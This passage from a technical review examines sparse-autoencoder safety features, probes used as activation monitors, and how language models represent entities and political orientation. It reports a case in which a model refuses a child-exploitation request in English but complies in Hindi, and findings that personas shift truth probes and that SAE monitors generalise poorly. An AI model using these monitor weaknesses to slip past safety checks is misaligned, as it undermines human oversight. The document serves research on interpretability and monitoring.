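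The published examples show how hard it is to remove only the concept. In a pair for extremist activities, the original describes a shooting game in which terrorist organisations take over a military camp. The rewrite changes the terrorist organisations to "enemy forces" but keeps the game's title, "Terror Attack", so a feature that responds to those words fires on both texts and looks irrelevant to terror. In a pair for cults, a persecuted member of the Almighty God Church becomes a persecuted Baptist, and nearly everything else stays the same. This pair contrasts two entities, so a feature for the church's name would be mistaken for a feature for the concept of a cult.

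### Frequency, precision and recall

Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if feature $j$ fires on the concept text of pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $D_{ij}$ be the same for the rewritten partner. For $n$ pairs, Weng and colleagues compute three numbers per feature:

$$\text{freq}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_{ij}(1 - D_{ij}), \qquad \text{precision}_j = \frac{\sum_i C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ij} + \sum_i D_{ij}}, \qquad \text{recall}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_{ij}$$

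Frequency is the share of pairs in which the feature fires on the concept text but not on its partner. Precision is the share of the feature's firings that occur on concept texts, and recall is the share of concept texts on which it fires.

For example, suppose a feature behaves as follows on 100 pairs:

| | Fires on partner | Silent on partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires on concept text** | 10 pairs | 30 pairs |
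| **Silent on concept text** | 0 pairs | 60 pairs |

The feature fires on 40 concept texts and on the partners of 10 of them. Its frequency is 30/100 = 0.30, its precision is 40/50 = 0.80 and its recall is 40/100 = 0.40. If the 10 partners came from pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on the concept text, its precision and recall would stay the same, but its frequency would rise to 0.40.

Weng and colleagues keep a feature if its precision exceeds 0.75 and its recall exceeds 0.2, so this feature passes. They set the recall threshold low because a feature for one kind of insult should fire on only a small part of the violent texts, and a strict threshold would leave only the most general features. They applied the filter to a benchmark with more than 70 risk categories. Each dictionary has 20,480 features, which makes about 1.4 million feature-category pairs to test, so a few features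 may well have passed by chance.

A precision of 0.80 on balanced pairs is also a poor guide to precision in real use. If only 1% of a chatbot's queries involved the concept, and the feature still fired on 40% of those and 10% of the rest, only about 4% of the queries it fired on would involve the concept. The true figure would probably be higher, because ordinary queries resemble concept texts far less than the partners in the balanced pairs do.

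Frequency is instead used to compare whole autoencoders before generating written explanations. $L_{0,t}$ counts the features whose frequency exceeds a threshold $t$, and $I_{CDF}$ is the average frequency over all features. Weng and colleagues set $t$ to 0.25 because it separated the autoencoders they were comparing. This value also has a theoretical justification, since a feature that fires independently on each text with probability $p$ has an expected frequency of $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25. $I_{CDF}$ has no threshold, so features that fire at random raise it too.

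### Choosing the sparsity and the site

Weng and colleagues trained six autoencoders at layer 17 with different values of $k$, five on the MLP output and one on the residual stream after it. The last column of the table shows how much the model's next-token loss increases when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Site | $k$ | Features with frequency above 0.25 | Safety features | Loss increase |
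|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 20 | 130 | 366 | 0.124 |
| MLP output | 200 | 406 | 1,160 | 0.069 |
| MLP output | 500 | 215 | 775 | 0.048 |
| MLP output | 1,000 | 25 | 264 | 0.020 |
| MLP output | 2,000 | 3 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Residual stream | 200 | 120 | 505 | 1.095 |

Reconstruction keeps improving as $k$ grows, but the number of safety features peaks at $k = 200$ and then falls to zero, so picking the autoencoder with the best reconstruction would have left a researcher with no safety features. An autoencoder that is allowed to use 2,000 features for a vector of 2,048 entries can reconstruct it well without learning features that are meaningful on their own. Weng and colleagues add that safety subjects are rare and take up a small part of the activation space, so a dictionary that spreads its features more evenly has fewer for them. They reproduced the effect in a toy model with 20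 dimensions and 40 features.

The low-compute count with $t = 0.25$ ranks the six autoencoders in almost the same order as the number of safety features does, with only two adjacent autoencoders swapped. Weng and colleagues treat this as validation of their metric, but much of the agreement is to be expected because both counts depend on how features fire on the same kind of text pairs.

At $k = 200$, the MLP output gave 1,160 safety features and the residual stream gave 505, but the two autoencoders differ too much in quality for these counts to show that safety concepts are mainly in the MLP output. The residual-stream autoencoder raises the loss by 1.095. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model then gives the correct next token only about a third of its former probability (as a geometric average). With the MLP-output autoencoder, that probability falls by about 7%.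 Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an error in the residual stream damages everything that earlier layers wrote, while an error in one MLP output leaves the rest of the stream intact. Still, an autoencoder that raises the loss this much has probably missed a good deal of what the stream contains.

Massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries of the residual stream, concentrated at a few tokens, may have contributed to the problem. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of ten models and found a strong effect in Qwen-2.5-7B, where 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. When they removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside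 it fell by about a third. They did not test the 3B model that Weng and colleagues used, so it's only a guess that the same thing happened there.

Diera and Scherp's probes did best on the residual stream, so the two counts don't measure amounts of information either. At layer 17, the stream also contains the output of the 17 layers before it, so 200 features capture a much larger share of the MLP output alone than of the stream.

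Which features an autoencoder finds also depends on the training run. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders per model from different random starting points and counted a feature as shared if another run had learned nearly the same direction. In the five most affected models, only 47 to 63% of features were shared. A second run of Safe-SAIL would probably find a similar number of safety features, but many would be different.

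The total of 1,758 features doesn't show how the number of features varies by layer either. If it includes the 1,160 features from layer 17, the other four layers together contributed only about 600. But Weng and colleagues chose the value of $k$ that worked best at layer 17, and another value might suit layers 8 or 35 better. They used layer 17 for these trials because they assumed that abstract concepts are easier to interpret in middle layers. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4, reasoning that it should contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

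### Written explanations and their scores

To label the features that passed the filter, Weng and colleagues ran the autoencoders on 200,000 further texts, a quarter of them risky and most of the rest from the Pile, a public collection of mixed text. They sorted each feature's activations into levels, picked examples from every level, and asked a large reasoning model to describe what the feature responds to.

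They then scored the explanations by simulation. A language model is given only the explanation and a new text, and predicts where the feature will fire. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. Predicting the activation at every token takes a lot of compute, so they split each text into eight segments and had the model predict only whether the feature fires in each. In the paper's illustration with four segments, the feature fires in the first, third and fourth, and the model predicts the first and third, for a score of about 0.6. The segment scores correlated at 0.8 with token-by-token scores and took 55% less compute.

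The scores were fairly low. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the best explanations, with an average score of 0.33, and 80% of them scored above 0.2, Weng and colleagues' threshold for calling a feature interpretable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.29 and QwQ-32B 0.19. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variance in a feature's activations. These explanations are good enough for browsing the features, but anyone building on a particular feature should look at the texts that activate it.

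An explanation can also score well even though it is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation that it fires on every "stop" gets a high score, because it covers all the real firings and the score barely penalizes false positives. Similarly, the explanation "sexual content" might score well for a feature that fires only on the titles of Chinese video sites.

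Automatic explanations of features can also be plainly wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, examined a feature in Gemma-2-9B that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989. Its automatic explanation was that it represented the names of researchers and scientific authors.

### Recognising adult websites

Weng and colleagues used the features to study how the model represents particular entities. They gave it only the addresses of 20 adult websites and asked for each site's main function 50 times. The model's confidence was measured as the share of answers that called the site an adult site. They also recorded which features fired on the first few tokens after the address. Repeating the questions makes the confidence estimates more precise, but the sample is still 20 sites.

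Three features stood out, all with explanation scores above 0.4. One, from layer 26, has a general explanation that covers sexually explicit or suggestive text in several languages. The other two, from layer 17, respond more to the surface of a text. One fires on number combinations that Chinese adult sites use to get past filters, on typical parts of web addresses and on some programming syntax. The other fires on Chinese terms for adult entertainment, especially next to phrases such as "free" and "online viewing".

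The controls were 20 ordinary sites and 20 invented ones whose names borrow parts of real adult addresses. The layer-26 feature was close to zero on the ordinary sites and on most of the invented ones, so it doesn't just react to suggestive spelling. It fired moderately on some invented sites, which the model typically described with high confidence as real adult content. The feature thus follows the model's classification even when that classification is wrong, which is the right behaviour for a monitor meant to report how the model classifies a website. This also distinguishes it from known-entity features, which respond to whether the model recognises a name at all.

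OnlyFans is the exception, because all three features barely fired even though the model was highly confident that it is an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model relies on features they did not observe, or that it connects OnlyFans only weakly with explicit content. The second explanation fits poorly with the model's confident answers. The relevant direction may also have been present but ranked outside the top 200, as happened with violence in the report of the stabbing at the football match. A linear probe on the full activation at layer 26 could detect this.

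The experiment doesn't show whether the layer-26 feature takes part in recognising a site. The recording starts after the address, and layer 26 is almost three quarters of the way through the model. By then, the model may already have classified the site and begun preparing its answer. The feature would track confidence just as well if it only reflected an answer computed elsewhere in the model.

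### From single words to a refusal

Weng and colleagues also used autoencoders at five layers to follow a single English request through the model. The request was about selling a child for sexual exploitation, and the model refused it. In the earliest layers, the active features responded to single words for trade, family and sex. At layer 17, features for transactions and for sexual exploitation and trafficking fired, which means the model had connected the words into a scene. Features for abuse and sexual crime followed at layer 26, and a feature for restricted content that requires moderation fired at layer 35. The researchers found a similar progression in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the model responded safely in all three.

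In Hindi, the model gave a muddled reply that went along with the request. The features for the word "sell" had already changed in the earliest layers, from trade to non-Latin characters. Most of the later safety features fired much more weakly than in English:

| Layer | What the features respond to | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Sexual exploitation and trafficking (three features) | 0.62, 0.47, 0.42 | 0, 0.18, 0.34 |
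| 26 | Sexual violence and crime (two features) | 0.33, 0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
| 35 | Restricted content requiring moderation | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Weng and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't understand these concepts in Hindi. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out at least two other explanations. One is that the model does understand them, but the dictionary learned features that work only in some languages. In Gemma-2-9B, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUC of 0.99, but with an AUC of only 0.64 when they translated the texts into French. The feature did not fire on the French phrase at all, though Gemma presumably understands it, and it fired less in each of the 15 languages they tried than in English.

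The model's Hindi may also be poor. Its reply was barely coherent, and if it processed the whole sentence poorly, all its features would be weak, including the safety ones. But general features for adult content at layer 26 rose in Hindi, including the one from the website test. So the model seems to have detected that the request was sexual but not that it was about exploitation.

An ordinary probe would help separate these explanations. A researcher could collect a few hundred harmful and harmless requests in both languages, train one probe on the English activations at layer 17 and another on the Hindi ones, and test both on new Hindi requests. If the Hindi-trained probe does well while the SAE features don't activate, the activations contain the information and the SAE's dictionary missed it. If both probes fail, it is more likely that the model doesn't represent the concept. Larger comparisons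 of refusals across languages exist, but this one uses a single example per language.

It's also too early to call the progression a chain of reasoning, as Weng and colleagues do. The word features come before the scene features, but showing that one causes the other would require deleting the word features at layer 8 and checking whether the exploitation features at layer 17 weaken. Also, a feature that appears at layer 17 but has no counterpart at layer 8 might reflect something the model worked out at any layer from 9 to 17, so the evidence only places the scene between a quarter of the way and halfway through the model.

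In preliminary trials, changing a few of the features shifted the model's behaviour in the direction their explanations suggest. Weng and colleagues say these trials are not a systematic causal test of the full set. All of their results come from one model of 3 billion parameters, and the website and language comparisons are case studies with a handful of features. The same concepts may not appear at layers 17 and 26 of another model, or even at the same relative depths, so the search would need to be repeated there.

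### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If a dictionary separates a model's concepts, a classifier built on a few of its features should need fewer examples and be more robust than one built on thousands of raw activation values. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. They used layer 20, just under halfway through the model, because ordinary probes did best there. For each SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them.

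A naive comparison can favour whichever method has more variants to try, so the study simulated a researcher who tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and reports its AUC on test data. It then checked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods raised the test AUC. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated researcher picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. With few examples or unbalanced classes, SAE probes did not help on average either. In direct comparisons, they showed no advantage over logistic regression when some of the labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. The last result is the most worrying for safety, because a monitor will receive kinds of requests that are missing from its training data.

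Tam's results on party affiliation in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fit this pattern. Among the layers compared earlier, the probe on SAE features did better than the probe on the full vector only at layer 0, where both were close to chance.

Most of the later disagreement concerns texts in which the evidence is spread over many tokens. An SAE probe can take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which is called max-pooling, so that a single violent sentence in a long story is enough. This makes little sense for the raw entries of an activation, because single entries rarely mean anything on their own. When Kantamneni and colleagues added max-pooling, the share of datasets on which SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a way to use all tokens as well:

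$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. The probe learns a vector $v$ that scores each token and a vector $q$ that sets each token's weight. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% against a toolkit that included this probe.

Two months later, Tillman and Mossing (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion about SAE probes in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. Working at OpenAI, they used a dictionary of about 512,000 features and a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model than Gemma-2-9B. Their tasks included detecting violence and harassment in passages that experts had labelled by hand. Max-pooled SAE probes beat probes on raw activations. But their raw probes used either the last token or the maximum of each entry across tokens,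 and they did not test the attention-style probe described above. Their result therefore agrees with what Kantamneni and colleagues found before they strengthened the ordinary probes.

Tillman and Mossing prefer a different method when there is computing power to spare. They put the passage into a prompt, asked the model whether the passage contained a given subject, such as violence, and fitted an ordinary probe on the activations that followed. This method needed fewer labelled examples and generalised well, but it required running the model a second time for each passage.

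The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing all the conflicting results to pooling, because the studies also differ in the features they select, the classifiers they fit and the baselines they use, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. This is fair, but SAE probes have so far shown less of an advantage when compared with stronger baselines.

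Some of the gap could come from badly labelled datasets, since nobody knows which concepts a real language model uses. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. So current autoencoders miss or blur features that a probe trained on labels can find.

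The ordinary probe is better for plotting a layer curve, and a missing SAE feature at some layer shouldn't count as evidence that the concept isn't readable there. SAE features are more useful for finding out what a probe has picked up. In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues used, a single feature distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a probe on the last token could do well without learning anything about who wrote the text. Kantamneni and colleagues could also have found this without an autoencoder, by running the ordinary probe over millions of tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. With an existing dictionary, though, it takes only a few minutes to check whether a probe for extremism is really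 responding to names, web addresses or punctuation.

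## Named people, places and political figures

When a text contains a name, a probe can respond to the words in the name, to words that usually appear near it, or to information the model has derived about the person, place or group. Researchers have studied this closely for cities, athletes and historical figures, but much less for politicians. None of the studies below reports layer-by-layer results for the names of extremist groups.

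### From word pieces to an entity

Tokenizers split most names into several tokens. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used about 77,000 names of places and historical figures, and Pythia-2.8B's tokenizer split 97% of them, typically into three.

Suppose the prompt is "Angela Merkel was born in the city of", and the tokenizer splits the name into "Angela", "Mer" and "kel". On the standard account, the model completes the sentence in three steps:

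1. In early layers, attention heads copy information from "Angela" and "Mer" to "kel", the last token of the name.
2. MLPs in early and middle layers respond to the combination and add attributes of the person, such as Germany, politics and Hamburg.
3. In later layers, attention heads at "of" pick out the attribute that the prompt asks for, here Hamburg, and copy it from "kel" to "of".

This account draws on work by several groups. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) credit Nanda and colleagues (2023) with showing how the tokens are joined, Meng and colleagues (2022) with the role of early MLPs, and Geva and colleagues (2023) with identifying the heads that extract the attribute.

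Ferrando and colleagues then used activation patching to find a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran the model on a prompt with a name it had learned facts about and on another with a name it hadn't. They then copied single activations from the first run into the second and measured how much this restored the first run's answer. In the 2B model, two of the heads that extract attributes for all kinds of entity are in layers 18 and 20 of 26, at relative depths of 0.69 and 0.77. They patched the residual stream and the attention heads, so the results support the first and third steps more directly than the second.

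Yu and colleagues (2024) later used the same steps to explain errors. They proposed that a model gets a fact wrong either because its early MLPs add too little information about the entity or because its upper layers fail to extract the right attribute. In the second case, a probe on the name could find the correct attribute even though the model's answer is wrong.

The three steps also mean that the depth at which a fact becomes readable depends on the token. A politician's party should be readable at the last token of the name at a much earlier layer than at the end of the prompt. If the prompt asks about something else, such as the politician's birthplace, the party may never reach the end of the prompt.

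### Places and dates

The best-known layer curves for entities come from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They took the activation at the last token of a name in the Llama-2 models and used ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to predict a place's coordinates or a person's year of death. They measured success by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

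where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average every time. At 60% of the depth, $R^2$ for coordinates was 0.88 in the 7B model and 0.91 in the 70B model, and for year of death it was 0.79 and 0.84. Gurnee and Tegmark described such representations as "the basic ingredients of a world model".

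Barenholtz tested how much of this information a probe can recover without a large language model, using static word embeddings such as GloVe and Word2Vec. These give each word one fixed vector of 300 entries, computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. The vectors contain some geographic information because vocabulary varies by region. For example, the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "organising", while those of western places lie closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

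The table gives $R^2$ on the same held-out names. To compare at equal size, Barenholtz also reduced Llama-2-7B's 4,096-entry activation to its 300 main directions of variation.

| Vector | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec, average of words | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
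| Llama-2-7B, layer 0, average of tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, 300 directions | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24, full | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Layer 0 is again the embedding. The size of the vector hardly matters, since reducing it to 300 directions lowers $R^2$ by only 0.01 to 0.02. At equal size, the better static embedding reaches roughly two thirds of the model's $R^2$, and the rest requires the model's layers.

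Reading only the last token also exaggerates the rise in the year-of-death curve, from 0.31 to 0.78. Averaging the embeddings of all the name's tokens already gives 0.52, so nearly half of the rise comes from starting with a single piece of the name. For latitude, averaging removes only about a tenth of the rise.

Barenholtz then used static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, so that a city and a person with the same name have different vectors. On names with such a vector, the static vectors scored 0.79 for each coordinate, while Llama-2-7B scored 0.89 and 0.90. For year of death, the static vectors scored 0.80, and Llama-2-7B's 0.82 was not reliably better. The comparison favors the static vectors because each one is already tied to a specific entity, which the model has to infer from the name, and because the datasets also come from Wikipedia.

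The model thus outperforms averaged word vectors largely because it identifies which place or person a name refers to, roughly as the first two steps above describe. The curve is still good evidence that the layers process names, but much weaker evidence that they build a map or a timeline.

Much of the accuracy also comes from coarse information. Predicting each place's position as the average for its country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Predicting death dates from the century alone gives 1.00. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude is 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe, and no model tested orders figures well by date of death within a century. Barenholtz concludes that the model mostly sorts names into the right country or century.

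One of the controls suggests that Llama-2-7B's activations contain more about position within a country than the first probe recovers. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country and fitted a new probe to the rest. Within countries, the new probe's correlation for latitude was 0.55, higher than the first probe's. Presumably the ordinary fit favours weights that separate countries, because this reduces the squared error most, and so it captures finer detail less well.

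The probes failed when Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data. For every representation, including Llama-2-7B's activations, their predictions for places on the missing continents were less accurate than guessing the average coordinates of those places. A probe for political party or extremism might have the same problem. If all its training names come from one country, good results on new names from that country are weak evidence that it works on names from elsewhere.

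### Recognised and unrecognised names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that respond to whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete facts about each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

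They then ran pretrained sparse autoencoders at every layer on the last token of each name. For feature $j$ at layer $l$, the separation score is

$$s_{l,j} = f^{\text{known}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j},$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities in that group on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 85% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.80. Reversing the subtraction finds features for unknown entities.

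In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores peaked around layer 9 of 26, a relative depth of 0.35, and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four kinds of entity were also in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. The best features were quite sensitive to spelling. The known-entity feature fired on "Michael Jordan", while the unknown-entity feature fired on "Michael Joordan". On 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often.

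Models tend to know more about names that are common in their training text, so these features might respond to how common a name is rather than to whether the model has facts about it. The distinction matters little for predicting whether a model has facts about an entity, but it matters for a group whose name is in the news while little else has been written about it.

For a causal test, Ferrando and colleagues added feature directions to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, at the last token of the name and the fixed tokens after the question. With the unknown-entity direction added, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, saying for instance that it lacked access to the information. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals and could make the model invent a birth date for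 a made-up player. (These refusals concern missing knowledge and have nothing to do with harm.)

The additions were about twice the length of the residual stream, so they may have pushed the model into states that no ordinary text produces. Ferrando and colleagues avoided this problem in a second intervention by changing every matrix that writes to the stream so that none could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals dropped sharply. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

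The features also affect the third step in the earlier example. The heads that extract attributes attend more to the last token of a known name than to the last token of an unknown one. Adding the unknown-entity direction at that token reduced this attention even for known names, which makes it harder for later layers to retrieve the facts. So in Gemma 2 2B, information that becomes readable around layer 9 influences heads in layers 18 and 20. It is unclear which layer first writes this information.

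A model can recognise a name and still answer incorrectly. In an older and smaller chat model, Gemma 2B IT, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature at layer 13 of 18 that activates on text about unknown or undisclosed facts. Its activation just before the answer separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of 0.73.

### Lawmakers on a left–right scale

Language models have a good deal of information about individual politicians. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), the researchers had a language model compare pairs of US senators, then used the Bradley–Terry model to turn the results into a score for each senator. The difference between two senators' scores predicts the result of their comparison. The scores correlated highly with DW-NOMINATE, a standard liberal–conservative scale based on how members of Congress vote.

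Some senators vote against their own party because they find its position too moderate, and DW-NOMINATE then places them nearer the centre. The language model's comparisons put them at the extremes, and the resulting scale predicted people's judgements of senators better than DW-NOMINATE did. But comparisons in a model's output don't show at which layer this information is available.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to the outputs of attention heads and used the probes' weights as steering directions, which shifted the model's ideology as measured by DW-NOMINATE. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, summarise their finding on depth as a tendency for politically sensitive features to lie in mid-to-late layers.

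This is the closest any of these studies comes to individual politicians, but a probe for a left–right score has the same weakness as a probe for coordinates. The two parties in Congress now barely overlap on the scale, so a probe that detected only party would get a high $R^2$. The correlation between predicted and true scores within each party would be more informative, as the correlation within countries was for places.

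### Three answers about depth

Three other studies looked for political orientation inside Llama 3.1 8B, and at first sight they disagree about where it is.

Gurgurov and colleagues fitted a probe to the output of each attention head, using 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head, in layer 30 of 32, reached an accuracy of 0.90. Layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also had heads above 0.80. The best accuracy is probably slightly inflated because it was selected from 1,024 heads. Layers 11 and 13 are only 34% and 41% of the way through the model, so "mid-to-late" is a loose description of where the accurate heads are.

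Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked at single neurons in the MLPs. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on left-leaning answers about a topic, such as immigration, and another on right-leaning answers. They then ran both copies on the same text and scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between them:

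$$S = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a^{\text{right}}_t - a^{\text{left}}_t\big)^2}$$

Here $a_t$ is the neuron's activation at token $t$ of the model's answers, and $T$ is the number of those tokens. Neurons above a fixed threshold for all six topics count as general political neurons. They made up about 4.35% of neurons. Most were in the topmost layers, in Llama 3.1 8B as well as in a smaller Llama model and two Qwen2.5 models.

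Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied what changes inside a model when a prompt tells it to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. They collected activations for 9,493 common words and built axes from pairs of opposites, such as liberal–conservative and good–bad. In Llama 3.1 8B with no persona prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" were also nearer "good" under the liberal persona (0.75), as were words nearer "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.79). These opposite patterns appeared by about halfway through the layers and grew stronger in later ones.

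Kozlowski and colleagues could build the liberal–conservative axis at every layer they examined, with or without a persona. The persona's effect on how that axis lines up with other axes appears by half depth.

| Study | Contrast | Part of the model | Depth in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Liberal and conservative texts | Output of each attention head | Best at layer 30, good from layer 11 |
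| Zhang and colleagues | Copies fine-tuned to the left and right | MLP neurons during answers | Mostly the topmost layers |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Liberal and conservative personas | Residual stream at the end of the prompt | From about half depth |

The three studies disagree, but they measured different things and their results are largely compatible. Differences between models can't explain the disagreement, since all three studies include Llama 3.1 8B.

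The accurate attention head in layer 30 may be repeating information that has been in the residual stream for half the model's layers. Tam's tweet sweep found that political party was clearly readable there from layer 14 onward in the instruction-tuned version of this model.

The neuron scores are biased towards late layers. Fine-tuning can change every layer, and each layer also receives altered input from earlier layers, so differences between the two copies of the model tend to grow with depth. With one threshold for all layers, a change of stance that begins in the middle layers could still show up mainly in the late layers.

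To test whether the general political neurons affect a model's answers, Zhang and colleagues copied these neurons' activations from a right-leaning version into the original model while it answered. Its answers shifted to the right on all topics. They copied all the neurons at once, but repeating the test one block of layers at a time would show whether the top layers matter as much as would be expected from the number of these neurons there.

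Political orientation in Llama 3.1 8B plausibly goes through three stages: it becomes readable in the first half of the layers, a persona changes its connection to other concepts around the middle, and the last layers turn it into a choice of words. No single experiment has traced all three. A single left–right axis may also be too crude. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns separate vectors for several political dimensions, on the view that their representations don't overlap.

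### When a persona changes the reading of a probe

The persona effect can distort a monitor. Kozlowski and colleagues trained linear probes for truth on uncontroversial statements, with no persona, and then applied them to controversial political claims. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three kinds of probe were 94 to 99% accurate on uncontroversial statements without a persona. For claims that liberals usually endorse, the standard linear probe's median probability of truth was 86% without a persona, 98% under the liberal persona and well below 50% under the conservative persona.

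Since the probe stayed the same, the activations must have changed. Across eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, the difference between personas was close to zero in early layers and appeared by roughly 40 to 50% of the way through the model. Probing an early layer would avoid the effect, but perhaps only because early layers represent the claims less fully.

The changes in how the axes lined up were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models at 75% of the depth. They also resembled the differences between static embeddings that Kozlowski and colleagues trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with an average correlation of 0.64. Asking a model to speak as a member of an extremist group might shift a harmfulness probe in the same way, though the study covers only mainstream American personas.

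### Before and after alignment training

Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably, could remove political information or leave it unused. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this training, using the tweet probe's partisan direction at layer 18. Higher scores along this direction mean more Republican text.

Tam gave 84 prompts to both the base model and the version with alignment training. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50, for "The ACLU fights for...", to 1.25, for "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", and its completions read as if each organisation had written them. After alignment training, the scores ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39, and the model described both organisations as an outsider would. The standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

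The base model's scores are hard to interpret because the direction comes from a probe on the aligned version, as Tam acknowledges. The two models' scores may also come from different tokens. The aligned model's replies start a new sentence ("The Heritage Foundation is a conservative think tank") instead of continuing the prompt, which suggests that the prompts were in chat format. If so, the aligned model was scored at a fixed marker after each prompt, and the base model at a word such as "promotes". Scores taken at the same marker each time would probably vary less, regardless of training. Running both models on the same plain text and scoring them at the same word would settle this.

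Tam also tracked five autoencoder features with recognisable political content, such as attacks on President Biden. They fired occasionally in the base model but stayed at zero on all 84 prompts in the aligned model. The format could again be part of the reason. One of the five, a feature for social justice advocacy, also fired in the base model on prompts about a healthy breakfast and buying a car, so its activity in that model isn't purely political.

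The steering experiment is more convincing. Tam added the same amount of a feature's direction at layer 18 of both models. With the anti-Biden feature, the base model called federal diversity programmes a joke, while the aligned model described them neutrally. Steering towards progressive advocacy shifted the base model's text the other way, but the aligned model's text stayed balanced.

Tam concludes that alignment training cuts the causal connection between the partisan direction and the output. "Weakens" seems more accurate, because amplifying the full partisan direction in the aligned model produced partisan text in Tam's earlier experiments. At the largest dose, the anti-Biden feature moved the partisan score by only 1.46, compared with 12 for the full direction, so the aligned model may need a stronger intervention. Either way, a monitor on an aligned model can still find partisan information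 that is absent from the model's answers.

Nearly all of the aligned model's scores were positive, which would make even neutral answers look slightly Republican. Tam attributes part of this to a feature for formal, numbered lists, which appeared mostly in Republican tweets, and most of it to the average position of congressional tweets. The second explanation doesn't quite fit the reported figures, because it implies that the tweets average about 0.11, while Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080. Unless the tweet scores were centred first, most of the offset remains unexplained. Applying a threshold from tweets to chat answers would be unwise.

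### Extremist groups and individual politicians

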